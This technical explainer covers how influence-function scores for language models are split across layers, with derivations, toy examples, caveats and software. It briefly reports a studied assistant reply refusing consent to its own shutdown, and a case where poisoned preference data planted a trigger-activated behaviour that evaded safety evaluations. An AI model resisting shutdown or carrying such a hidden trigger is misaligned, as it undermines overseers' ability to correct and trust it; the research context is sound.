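# Splitting influence scores by layer to locate where training data acts in a neural network

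## What does it mean for a training example to act in a layer?

Training-data attribution is the attempt to trace a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. One of its main tools is the influence score, an estimate of how much a single training example changed the model's behaviour on a single input. With one simplifying assumption, researchers can write this score as a sum with one term for each of a neural network's layers. Many of them have taken these terms to show where in the network the example acts.

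In the best-known case, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They looked for the training texts that influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to its own shutdown. Two of the highest-scoring texts were a science-fiction novel scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in the desert. When they split such scores by layer, the more abstract connections between training texts and replies seemed to be in the middle layers.

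Someone who wants to correct a model's behaviour would like to know which weights are responsible for it, as well as which training texts. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) presents the split by layer as a possible link to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. In a talk on the same work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, the speaker hopes to learn which parameter matrices the influential texts modify and which circuits those matrices belong to. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason to combine explanations based on data with those based on model components. Looking only at the data can overlook how different parts of the model process it, and studying the components alone can ignore the examples that shaped them.

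*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a practical case in which contaminated preference data (judgements about better and worse answers that developers use late in training) caused an unwanted behaviour. Standard safety evaluations missed the behaviour because a harmless-looking formatting instruction triggered it.

A large term for a layer might mark where the network carries out what the example taught it, or it might be a by-product of the approximation that makes the split possible.

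### Layers, weights and gradients

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part has several heads that work in parallel to move information between token positions. The MLP processes each position separately.

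Both parts take their input from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. The stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so later layers can use what much earlier layers contributed. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

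The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in all these matrices. Even a small model has many matrices. OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, has 16 layers, each with four attention matrices and three MLP matrices. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) counts 112 in total, excluding embeddings.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. For a text $z$ with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$, the loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the model gives to each token after the ones before it:

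$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, lists the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The simplest training step multiplies the gradient by a small number $\eta$, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Since the gradient is generally nonzero in every layer, training on one sentence changes all 112 matrices at once, and the procedure doesn't assign the sentence to any particular layer.

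Now take some other quantity $f$ that depends on the weights, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. To a first approximation, a step on $z$ changes it by

$$\Delta f \approx -\eta \, \nabla f \cdot \nabla L(z) = -\eta \sum_{\ell} \nabla_{\ell} f \cdot \nabla_{\ell} L(z)$$

where $\nabla_\ell$ keeps only the entries that belong to layer $\ell$. The dot product measures how similar the two examples are from the standpoint of the weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses a similarity of this kind to analyse how learning one example moves the prediction on another. A dot product is a sum over weights, so anyone can group its terms by layer. That is the split in its most elementary form.

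### The influence function

Later steps in a training run may reinforce or undo the change made by a single step. We therefore want to know how the model's answer would change if this example were added to the training set. The direct way to find out is to train again with the example added, or with it left out, and compare. Doing this for each example would take too much compute for a language model. The influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics into deep learning in 2017, estimates the result without retraining.

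Suppose that training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ examples. Give an example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training now minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

At the old minimum the average loss was flat. The extra term tilts it, and the weights slide until the slope of the original loss balances the new push. For small movements that slope equals the displacement multiplied by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Setting the two in balance gives

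$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla L(z), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

The chain rule then carries the shift in the weights over to $f$:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

To estimate the effect of adding one copy of the example, multiply by $1/N$.

The training gradient $\nabla L(z)$, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a displacement. If the average loss curves a hundred times more sharply along one weight than along another, and the two don't interact, then an equal push moves the first weight a hundredth as far. Weights usually do interact, so a push on layer 12 can shift the best setting for layer 3. Dividing the score cleanly by layer therefore requires the block-diagonal approximation, which sets interactions between layers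 to zero. The last factor, the query gradient $\nabla f$, measures how strongly the answer responds to a change in each weight. In Grosse et al., $f$ is the log-probability of a completion given its prompt, so a positive score means that adding the text to the training data would make the completion more likely.

Real networks break the assumptions of this derivation. Many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, and developers seldom train all the way to a minimum, so $H$ may have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Grosse and colleagues replace $H$ with a better-behaved approximation and add a positive constant, called damping, along its diagonal. With these changes, the formula instead estimates how the weights would respond to the extra example if training also penalized any departure from the current weights and outputs.

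Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that such repairs move the target away from the effect of leaving an example out, and that this effect is itself sensitive to randomness in training. Because training twice on the same data can yield two different models, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence by how the data shift the distribution of outputs over many runs. They also show that influence functions can be derived in this setting without the usual convexity assumption, which makes the method seem less arbitrary than its textbook derivation suggests.

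A training example can have a high influence score without containing the pattern or fact being studied, because it may share some other feature with the query. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence methods recovered those sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

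### Three meanings of "where"

Imagine that a model trains on the sentence "The Space Needle opened for the 1962 World's Fair in the city of Seattle." Later it receives the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", and "Seattle" has become a more likely completion than before. Where in the network did the sentence act? One could be asking any of these:

- Which weights did the sentence change, and by how much?
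- Through which of the changed weights did the probability of "Seattle" rise for this prompt?
- When the trained model completes the prompt, which layers carry out the computation that produces "Seattle"?

The answers can differ. The model may have predicted "1962" badly, so the largest changes went into weights that deal with dates and don't affect its answer to the prompt. "Seattle" may have become more likely mainly because an MLP near the top now raises its probability after "in the city of", whatever the landmark. The model may still get most of its answer from lower layers that associate the Space Needle with its city, and training on this sentence hardly changed those layers.

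A layer contribution is the part of an influence score that belongs to one layer. It estimates how much a training example raised the probability of an answer by changing that layer's weights, and it combines the estimated change in the weights with the answer's sensitivity to that change. A claim about mechanism, such as that middle layers perform abstract reasoning, is instead about the computation at run time. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction between data attribution, which studies how examples shape a model during training, and component attribution, which works mainly on the finished model as it produces an output. The paper adds that the two use similar techniques, including gradients. This may be one reason people confuse them.

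A layer's share of an influence score can differ from its role in computing the output, as a network with two weights shows. Suppose the output is $w_2 w_1 x$, with $w_1 = 4$, $w_2 = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, and the training example is the query itself, with a target above the current output of 2. The output has slope 0.5 in the first weight and slope 4 in the second. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its slope, and that change affects the output in proportion to the same slope, so each layer's contribution is proportional to its slope squared. The contributions are therefore in the ratio 0.25 to 16, and the second layer gets more than 98 per cent of the effect. Yet neither layer matters more when the network computes its output, since setting either weight to zero makes the output zero. A curvature correction would alter the shares, but they would still measure how much the update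 to each layer changes the output, not how much each layer contributes to computing it.

Experiments on facts in language models support the same conclusion. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a prompt, restores the model's internal state at chosen layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. On a Space Needle prompt, scrambling cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, and edited the weights of one layer at a time to force a chosen false answer. The average success score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer they tried except the last. The tracing results hardly helped predict success, explaining only a further 0.1 per cent of the variance once the edited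 layer was known.

This result shows that changing weights can change a model's answer even in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. This can happen because a new signal can enter the residual stream at many depths and still reach the output. But an optimized edit to one matrix is not a training step, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training data act far from where the model computes its answer.

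The run-time computation can also be spread across several places. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 and GPT-J should complete with "Apple". They blocked parts of the computation and observed that the predictions got worse. In their account, early MLPs add related attributes to the representation of the subject, information about the relation then moves to the end of the prompt, and attention heads in upper layers extract the answer. They saw this kind of extraction in about 70 per cent of predictions. The roles of these components also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models early attention layers contribute more to recall than MLPs do.

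The most direct comparison is in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied memorized passages, which the open Pythia models can continue word for word for 32 tokens. They simulated training steps at saved checkpoints and wrote each example's effect on the loss as a product of three factors: the size of the weight update, the sensitivity of the loss to changes in the weights, and the alignment between the direction of the update and the direction in which the loss changes fastest. When the alignment is near zero, the update has almost no effect on the prediction.

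In Pythia-1B, the largest updates went to the input embeddings, while sensitivity peaked in the lower layers. The embeddings also dominated the ranking of individual weights by influence. But when Eichin and colleagues set the top-ranked weights to zero, the model got worse on ordinary comparison texts as quickly as it lost the memorized ones. They concluded that the influence in the embeddings was an artifact of training and not part of how the model stores the memorized texts. When they excluded the embeddings from the ranking, zeroing a tiny fraction of the remaining weights stopped the verbatim recall, mostly with little damage elsewhere. They needed the zeroing experiment to tell where in the network high influence marked weights that matter at run time.

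## How is an influence score divided among layers?

The simplest influence score is the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. As in the previous section, it splits by layer without further assumptions.

TracIn extends the dot product to a whole training run. Developers usually save copies of the weights, or checkpoints, as training proceeds. TracIn takes the dot product at each checkpoint, multiplies it by the learning rate at that time, and adds up the results:

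$$\text{TracIn}(z) = -\sum_c \eta_c \, \nabla f(\theta_c) \cdot \nabla L(z,\theta_c) = \sum_\ell \Big( -\sum_c \eta_c \, \nabla_\ell f(\theta_c) \cdot \nabla_\ell L(z,\theta_c) \Big)$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the weights at checkpoint $c$ and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate. The second form only reorders the sum, so dividing the score by layer adds no further error. The score is still an approximation, because a few checkpoints are used in place of the whole training run. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) divided the score this way to compute separate TracIn scores for the first, second, third and last layers of a small text classifier.

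We can also say fairly exactly what one layer's term measures. Suppose a layer multiplies an input vector $a$ by its weight matrix $W$ to produce the output $s = Wa$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient with respect to $s$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then the outer product $\delta a^\top$. For one token of the query and one token of the training text (marked with a prime), the dot product of the two gradients is

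$$\langle \delta a^\top, \delta' a'^\top \rangle = (a \cdot a')(\delta \cdot \delta')$$

The first factor compares what enters the layer in the two texts. The second compares the changes to the layer's output that would help or hurt each text. For whole texts, the layer's term sums the product of these factors over all pairs of tokens. Both factors also depend on other layers, because the layers below produce $a$ and $\delta$ passes back through the layers above. Yeh and colleagues give this as a likely reason why gradients of the word embeddings, at the bottom of the network, can carry high-level information about a text.

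However, a serious weakness of the dot product is that it treats all weights as equally free to move, which amounts to replacing the curvature matrix with the identity matrix. Grosse and colleagues searched 100,000 training texts for those that most influenced an 810-million-parameter model to complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". The dot product's top text was about airbags and salvage titles for damaged cars. With a curvature correction, the top text was about Social Security payments and mentioned the Consumer Price Index. The correction improves the scores but makes them harder to divide among layers.

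### How curvature mixes the layers

Take a network with two weights, one in each layer, and suppose the average loss has this Hessian:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Because of the off-diagonal entries, moving one weight changes the slope of the loss along the other. If a training example pushes the first weight with strength 3 and the second not at all, multiplying the push $(3, 0)$ by $H^{-1}$ gives a displacement of $(2, -1)$. The second weight moves even though the example never pushed it, because this offsets some of the damage that moving the first weight does to the fit on the other data.

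Suppose the log-probability of the answer rises by 1 for each unit of either weight. The first weight moves by 2 and the second by −1, so the influence score is $2 - 1 = 1$. If we credit each layer with the effect of its own movement, the first layer gets 2 and the second gets −1. If we credit only the layer that the example pushed on, the first layer gets 1 and the second gets 0. Both divisions add up to the influence score, and the definition of influence gives no reason to prefer either.

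Setting the two off-diagonal entries to zero changes the displacement to $(1.5, 0)$, so both ways of counting give the first layer the entire score. It also raises the score from 1 to 1.5.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Grosse and colleagues use an approximation of this kind, but they first change what the score is meant to estimate. They cite 2022 work by Juhan Bae and others that separated the error of influence functions into five sources. The three largest came from non-unique minima and from stopping training early.

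The replacement target is the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the weights at the point where training stopped. The function gives the weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's new outputs on training example $i$ are from its current outputs. It is the loss at the new outputs minus the loss predicted by a straight-line extrapolation from the current outputs. For a language model, it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the current and new next-token predictions. The last term penalizes any change in the weights, and $\lambda$ is the damping constant.

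When $\epsilon$ is zero, only the two penalties remain. Neither can be negative and both are zero at $\theta^s$, so the current weights minimize the objective no matter where training stopped. A small positive $\epsilon$ moves the model towards fitting the new example, while the penalties keep its other predictions and its weights close to their current values.

This is a narrower counterfactual than retraining. Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points*, a teaching page, distinguishes a cold start, which means retraining from random weights without an example, from a warm start, which means continuing from the trained weights. Influence functions come closer to the warm start. The proximal Bregman response function has no cold-start version, because it ties the outputs to those of the existing model. An example that changed the network's internal organization early in training could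 therefore matter a great deal and still get a small score. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss the formation of complex circuits for much the same reason.

### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

Working out how the minimum moves as $\epsilon$ grows from zero gives a formula much like the classical one:

$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\epsilon} = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s), \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\left[J^\top H_{\hat y} J\right]$$

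The matrix $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. $J$ lists how quickly each output of the network changes with each weight, and $H_{\hat y}$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. The formula leaves out the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights, as if the network were linear in its weights near $\theta^s$. Without this term, $G$ never has negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible.

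The two-weight network from the previous section, with output $w_2 w_1 x$, $w_1 = 4$, $w_2 = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, shows what $G$ contains. The output's slopes in the two weights give $J = (0.5, 4)$. If the loss is half the squared error and this is the only training example, then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 2 \\ 2 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries are 2, so the layers interact. The matrix has no inverse until we add damping, because raising one weight while lowering the other can leave the output unchanged.

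For a language model that turns its final outputs into probabilities in the usual way, $G$ equals the Fisher information matrix, which researchers can estimate by sampling from the model. They run ordinary text through the model, draw a next token at each position from its predictions, compute gradients as if those tokens were the right answers, and average the products of these gradients. Grosse and colleagues call these gradients pseudo-gradients to distinguish them from the gradients of the real training text. Using the real next tokens would produce a different matrix with worse properties.

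### From K-FAC to EK-FAC

A model with 52 billion weights has a curvature matrix with 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns, which is too large to store, let alone invert. James Martens and Roger Grosse published Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) in 2015 to make such matrices manageable, originally to speed up training.

K-FAC assumes that pseudo-gradients in different layers are uncorrelated. This yields the block-diagonal approximation, with one block $G_\ell$ for each layer.

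Even one block is too large. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its curvature block has 16 trillion entries. K-FAC therefore also assumes that the inputs to a layer are independent of the pseudo-gradients at its output. The pseudo-gradient of a weight matrix is an outer product of these two vectors, so under this assumption the block splits into two small factors:

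$$G_\ell \approx A_{\ell-1} \otimes S_\ell, \qquad A_{\ell-1} = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \quad S_\ell = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying each entry of one factor by the whole of the other. In the example, the factors have 1 million and 16 million entries. Inverting the product only requires inverting each factor. If $V$ is a gradient arranged in the shape of the layer's weight matrix, multiplying it by the inverse curvature gives $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$.

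EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, reduces some of the error caused by the independence assumption within the layer. The eigenvectors of a curvature block are the directions in which its curvature acts separately, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. K-FAC computes both the eigenvectors and the eigenvalues from the two factors. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but remeasures the curvature along each one as the average squared pseudo-gradient in that direction. There are only as many eigenvalues as weights, so a computer can store them all.

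The correction matters for transformers because a weight matrix acts on every token in a text, and its pseudo-gradient sums the contributions of those tokens. The curvature would grow in proportion to the text's length $T$ if the contributions were independent, and to $T^2$ if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues suppose that the dependence varies by direction, with grammatical roles perhaps nearly independent between tokens and the general topic shared across a long passage. They fit the factors as though tokens were independent and then measure the eigenvalues on the complete sums, which captures only part of the dependence.

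Damping in EK-FAC adds a constant to every eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues set it separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue:

$$\lambda_\ell = 0.1 \times \text{mean}(\Lambda_\ell)$$

where $\Lambda_\ell$ contains the eigenvalues for layer $\ell$. A direction of average curvature then has its gradient product divided by 1.1 times the mean, and an almost flat direction by about 0.1 times the mean. So a flat direction can count for at most about eleven times as much as an average one. Without damping there would be no limit.

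*Better Training Data Attribution via...* (2025) approximates the inverse differently, using EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver. The solver's first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and later steps move closer to the answer from inverting the full damped curvature matrix. This should make the total score more accurate, but it also brings back the interactions between layers, which make it ambiguous how to divide credit among them.

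### The sum over layers

Once the curvature is block-diagonal, its inverse is block-diagonal too. Following Grosse and colleagues, write $q = -\nabla f(\theta^s)$ and $r = \nabla L(z,\theta^s)$, so that the minus sign of the influence formula sits in $q$, and let $\hat G$ be the EK-FAC approximation. The layer-$\ell$ part of $r$ now meets only the layer-$\ell$ block of the inverse and the layer-$\ell$ part of $q$. The score becomes

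$$I_f(z) \approx q^\top(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1} r = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} q_\ell^\top(\hat G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1} r_\ell$$

Each term on the right is a layer contribution. The score splits this way because Grosse and colleagues set the cross-layer curvature to zero to make the inversion tractable, and they call the split the "silver lining" of that assumption. The score would divide just as cleanly for a network whose layers interacted strongly, so the split is not experimental evidence that layers act separately.

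The choice can greatly affect the shares. In the two-weight network, when the query is also the training example, the layer contributions are in the ratio 1 to 64 with the complete damped $G$. Dropping the off-diagonal entries and using very little damping makes them almost equal.

Adding up layer contributions also assumes small changes, as does TracIn. If $w_1$ rises from 4 to 5 and $w_2$ from 0.5 to 1, the output rises from 2 to 5. The first-order effect is 0.5 from the first weight and 2 from the second. The remaining 0.5 comes from changing both together and belongs to neither layer. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about training examples. A group's influence equals the sum of its members' influences only under a first-order approximation, and the effects of real retraining don't add up this way. They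 add a second-order term to capture some of the interaction between examples, but still use EK-FAC for the curvature.

Grosse and colleagues tested their EK-FAC scores against the proximal Bregman response function on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter language model. The EK-FAC scores matched it more closely than gradient dot products did, and about as closely as scores from LiSSA, a much slower iterative method that doesn't separate the layers. But they compared only total scores, and errors in different layers can cancel in the total, so the test provides little evidence about the accuracy of any single layer's term.

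### Layers and tokens together

A training text's gradient is also a sum over its tokens, $r_\ell = \sum_t r_{\ell,t}$. Substituting this into the formula gives a finer division:

$$I_f(z) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_\ell^\top(\hat G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1} r_{\ell,t}$$

The result is a matrix with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Summing a row gives that layer's contribution, and summing a column gives the contribution of the update at that token. For the shutdown query, Grosse and colleagues show such a matrix with nine groups of layers and 512 tokens.

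A token's term carries information from the whole text, so a column does not measure the influence of a single word. The activations at that position depend on the tokens before it, and the gradient arriving there depends on the tokens after it. If attention heads gathered information about a sentence at its final full stop, the full stop could get a large term even though removing it would hardly matter. The terms are also offset by one position because the model predicts the next token. When "George" is the influential prediction in "President George Washington", the highlighted token is "President".

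The signs are also hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues found the matrix useful for locating the important part of a long text, but learned little from whether a token's term was positive or negative.

More direct versions estimate the effect of erasing a token, either as an input or as an output to predict. For the query "Water is composed of", the simpler method gave a high value to the word "of" in a passage about hydrogen cars. The input version gave its highest value to "water", and the output version to "hydrogen".

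Grosse and colleagues also used token terms to flag texts whose influence fell on very few tokens. These texts often looked irrelevant to the query, so they were marked as probably spurious. The measure divides the square root of the sum of squared token terms by the sum of the terms' absolute values, and texts above two thirds are flagged. If the influence were spread equally over $n$ tokens, the measure would be $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the cutoff corresponds to about two tokens. The researchers don't know whether these sparse texts reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence.

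### Computing a layer profile

In practice, the calculation goes like this:

1. Fit the curvature. Run a sample of text through the model, compute pseudo-gradients, estimate the two factors for every weight matrix, and then correct the eigenvalues. One fit serves all queries on that model.
2. Compute the query gradient and multiply each layer's part by that layer's damped inverse curvature. Specialists call this preconditioning.
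3. Compute the gradient of each candidate training text and multiply it by the preconditioned query gradient, one layer at a time. Keep the separate products instead of only their sum.
4. Add neighbouring layers together if there are too many to show.
5. Average over training texts or queries, and convert to shares if the comparison requires it.

Preconditioning the query saves a lot of computation, since there are few queries and millions of candidate texts. Computing the candidates' gradients still takes the most compute, and doing so for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues compressed the preconditioned query gradients so that they could hold hundreds in memory and compare each training gradient with all of them. As an alternative that needs less compute, they picked 10,000 candidates by keyword overlap with the query. They warn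 that this can exclude texts that are abstractly related to the query but share few words with it, and a layer profile averaged over the remaining texts would inherit that bias.

### When contributions cancel

Layer contributions can be negative, so percentages can be misleading. Suppose a model has three layers with one weight each, and the damping is a tenth of the curvature. A training text produces the following numbers.

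| Layer | $q_\ell$ | $r_\ell$ | Curvature | Damping | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower | 3 | 22 | 10 | 1 | 66 / 11 = 6 |
| Middle | 10 | 11 | 20 | 2 | 110 / 22 = 5 |
| Upper | −9 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 | −49.5 / 5.5 = −9 |
| Total | | | | | 2 |

The lower layer's contribution is 300 per cent of the total, the middle layer's is 250 per cent, and the upper layer's is −450 per cent. These percentages are large mainly because the total is small. If the upper term were −10, the total would be 1 and the lower layer's share would double to 600 per cent, with no change in that layer. If the upper term were −12, the total would be −1 and the lower layer's share would be −600 per cent, even though its contribution would still be positive.

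Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids these very large shares and gives 30, 25 and 45 per cent. But the upper layer now looks the most important, and a reader can't tell that its contribution counts against the answer unless the chart also shows the signs. Reporting the raw contributions is safest for a single text.

Averaging profiles across texts can also hide large contributions, because those of opposite sign cancel. If a second text has contributions of −4, 5 and 9, the average of the two profiles is 1, 5 and 0. This suggests that the texts act almost entirely in the middle layer, although the upper layer has the largest contribution in magnitude for both. Converting each text to percentages before averaging would distort the result further, because the text with the smaller total would dominate.

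Correcting for curvature also changes the ranking of the layers in the table. The plain dot products are 66, 110 and −49.5, so the middle layer ranks first. After the correction, the lower layer ranks first because its curvature is half the middle layer's.

### Choices behind a profile

The split depends on which weights the calculation includes. Grosse and colleagues compute influence only for the MLP weights and hold the attention, embedding and normalization weights fixed. They give practical reasons, including that MLPs hold most of the parameters and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there, and acknowledge that they probably miss some influence. A middle-layer peak in one of their profiles is therefore a peak among MLPs, and it doesn't show whether the attention heads in the same layers matter more or less.

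A small group of parameters can make a large difference. In the classifier that Yeh and colleagues studied, 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the embeddings were biases, constants that a layer adds to its output. Over the training run, the biases had a larger summed gradient size than the ordinary weights, about 627,000 against 559,000, but moved only about a sixth as far. Yeh and colleagues left the biases out of their later scores.

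The profile also depends on how layers are grouped, since a narrow peak that shows up when the network is divided into ninths can disappear when it is divided into thirds. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues also split each curvature factor into two blocks to save memory, so their approximation ignores some interactions within layers as well as those between them.

The plain sum gives every layer's term the same weight, which may not produce the best scores. *Learning to Weight Parameters for...* (2025) found that gradients from some parts of an image-generating network predicted the effect of training on different subsets of data much better than gradients from other parts. Its method learns a weight for each group of parameters from the data, which improved attribution in vision and language tasks. Weighting the terms this way would also change how the score is divided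 among layers.

Damping is easy to overlook because papers usually mention it in only one line of their experimental details. The proximal Bregman objective uses one $\lambda$ to penalize parameter movement equally in all layers. Grosse and colleagues use a rule that penalizes movement more in layers with higher average curvature. Compared with that rule, a single constant for the whole network would restrain low-curvature layers more strongly and could change their shares of the influence score.

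### Software

*Kronfluence*, a PyTorch package, implements the method of Grosse and colleagues. The user fits the EK-FAC factors and then requests scores for every pair of query and training example. Each pair gets one score by default, but according to the documentation of *simple influence*, a smaller reference library, Kronfluence can also break scores down by layer and by token. It supports linear and convolutional modules, which in many transformers include the attention matrices, so a user need not repeat the restriction to MLPs. It does not cover embeddings or normalization weights.

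*Simple influence* also covers embeddings and two common kinds of normalization layer. It can't collect EK-FAC statistics for custom modules that hold their weights directly, so anyone using it on an unusual architecture should check that the profile includes every part of the network.

Bergson, a library from the research group EleutherAI, is more flexible but requires more work from the user. It can keep gradients separated by module, split attention gradients by head, and restrict the calculation to chosen modules. Its documentation lists scores per text and per token, so to get a layer profile, the user has to load the gradients for each module and multiply them. Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* lists six choices of curvature, including K-FAC, EK-FAC and the statistics that an optimizer gathers during training, so it is fairly easy to compute the same profile under several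 approximations. The total that a layer profile divides is only a rough estimate, since the documentation puts the correlation between scores from the methods that need less compute, including EK-FAC, and the effects of actual retraining at roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

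## What have layer profiles of large language models shown?

The claim that middle layers carry abstract generalization rests on two experiments by Grosse and colleagues. In the first, they drew layer profiles for several kinds of query. In the second, they ranked training texts by the contributions of the lower, middle or upper layers alone, then read the top texts in each ranking.

They studied four transformers that Anthropic had built for research, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and published profiles for the smallest and the largest. For each query they scored at least 10 million 512-token passages from the pretraining data and focused on those that made the completion more likely. They then divided the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model into nine equal groups, from bottom to top, and added up the contributions within each group.

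Some queries paired the start of a sentence with its correct ending, such as "Water is composed of" and "hydrogen and oxygen". Others were replies that an AI assistant, running on a larger model than any of the four, had given in conversation. The analysis covered only pretraining, not the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. The profiles therefore concern how pretraining made a model capable of giving such a reply, not why the finished assistant gave that reply rather than another.

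### The average over many queries

Grosse and colleagues first averaged influence over the 500 most influential texts for each of 50 randomly selected queries. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the average influence was nearly the same in all nine groups of layers. This is a reason to distrust scores from the last layer alone, which many earlier studies had used to save compute.

The average profile can be even when the profiles of individual queries are not. Suppose one query has 60 per cent of its influence in the lower third of the network, another has 60 per cent in the middle third, and another has 60 per cent in the upper third. If each query has 20 per cent in each of the other two parts, the average is exactly one third for each part of the network.

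None of the kinds of query that Grosse and colleagues describe leans to the lower layers. Some lean to the upper layers and the others mostly to the middle. If all 50 queries behaved like this, the lower third should fall short of its share in the average, but it doesn't. The leanings may be mild, or they may fade further down the ranking, since most of the profiles for single queries use the top 50 texts and the average uses the top 500. Some of the other queries may also lean to the lower layers. The published list has only 29 queries, so it leaves out at least 21 of the 50 in the average.

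The size of the scores may also affect the average. The top text has an influence of 0.452 for a query from the Gettysburg Address and 0.009 for the opening line of *Anna Karenina*. If the average used raw scores, a text like the first would count about fifty times as much as one like the second. The curvature correction, which rescales each layer separately, might also even out differences between layers.

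### Profiles for different kinds of query

Single queries have more distinctive profiles. This is the pattern that Grosse and colleagues report for the top 50 texts:

| Kind of query | Example | 52 billion parameters | 810 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | "Inflation is often measured using" | Upper layers | Upper layers |
| Memorized quotation | "Happy families are all alike;" | Upper layers | Upper layers |
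| Mathematics and code | A word problem about selling clips | Middle layers | No clear pattern |
| Translation | An English paragraph to put into Mandarin | Middle layers | Middle layers |
| Role-play | A plan for making paperclips, by a "superintelligent" agent | Mostly middle, with some influence at both ends | Mostly middle, with two exceptions |

The mathematics queries come from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In the example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the completion calculates the total step by step. The code queries give the first half of a common algorithm, such as binary search, and the completion is the rest. Grosse and colleagues replaced the variable names with single letters so that neither the model's predictions nor the influence scores could depend on words like "left" and "right".

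For three of the role-play queries, they also charted each of the top 500 texts, sorted by centre of mass, the average depth at which a text has its influence. The texts had influence at all depths, so a search confined to one part of the network would probably miss some of them. The centre of mass is only a rough guide to where a single text acts, because a text that acts entirely in the middle has the same centre of mass as one that acts half at the bottom and half at the top, and influence on role-play queries occurs in all three places.

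A profile only estimates where changes to the weights would make the completion more likely, though Grosse and colleagues present the profiles as insight into where a network stores generalizable information. They chart and describe the profiles' leanings toward certain layers but give no statistic for how strong a leaning is or how much it varies between queries of the same kind.

### What changes with the size of the model

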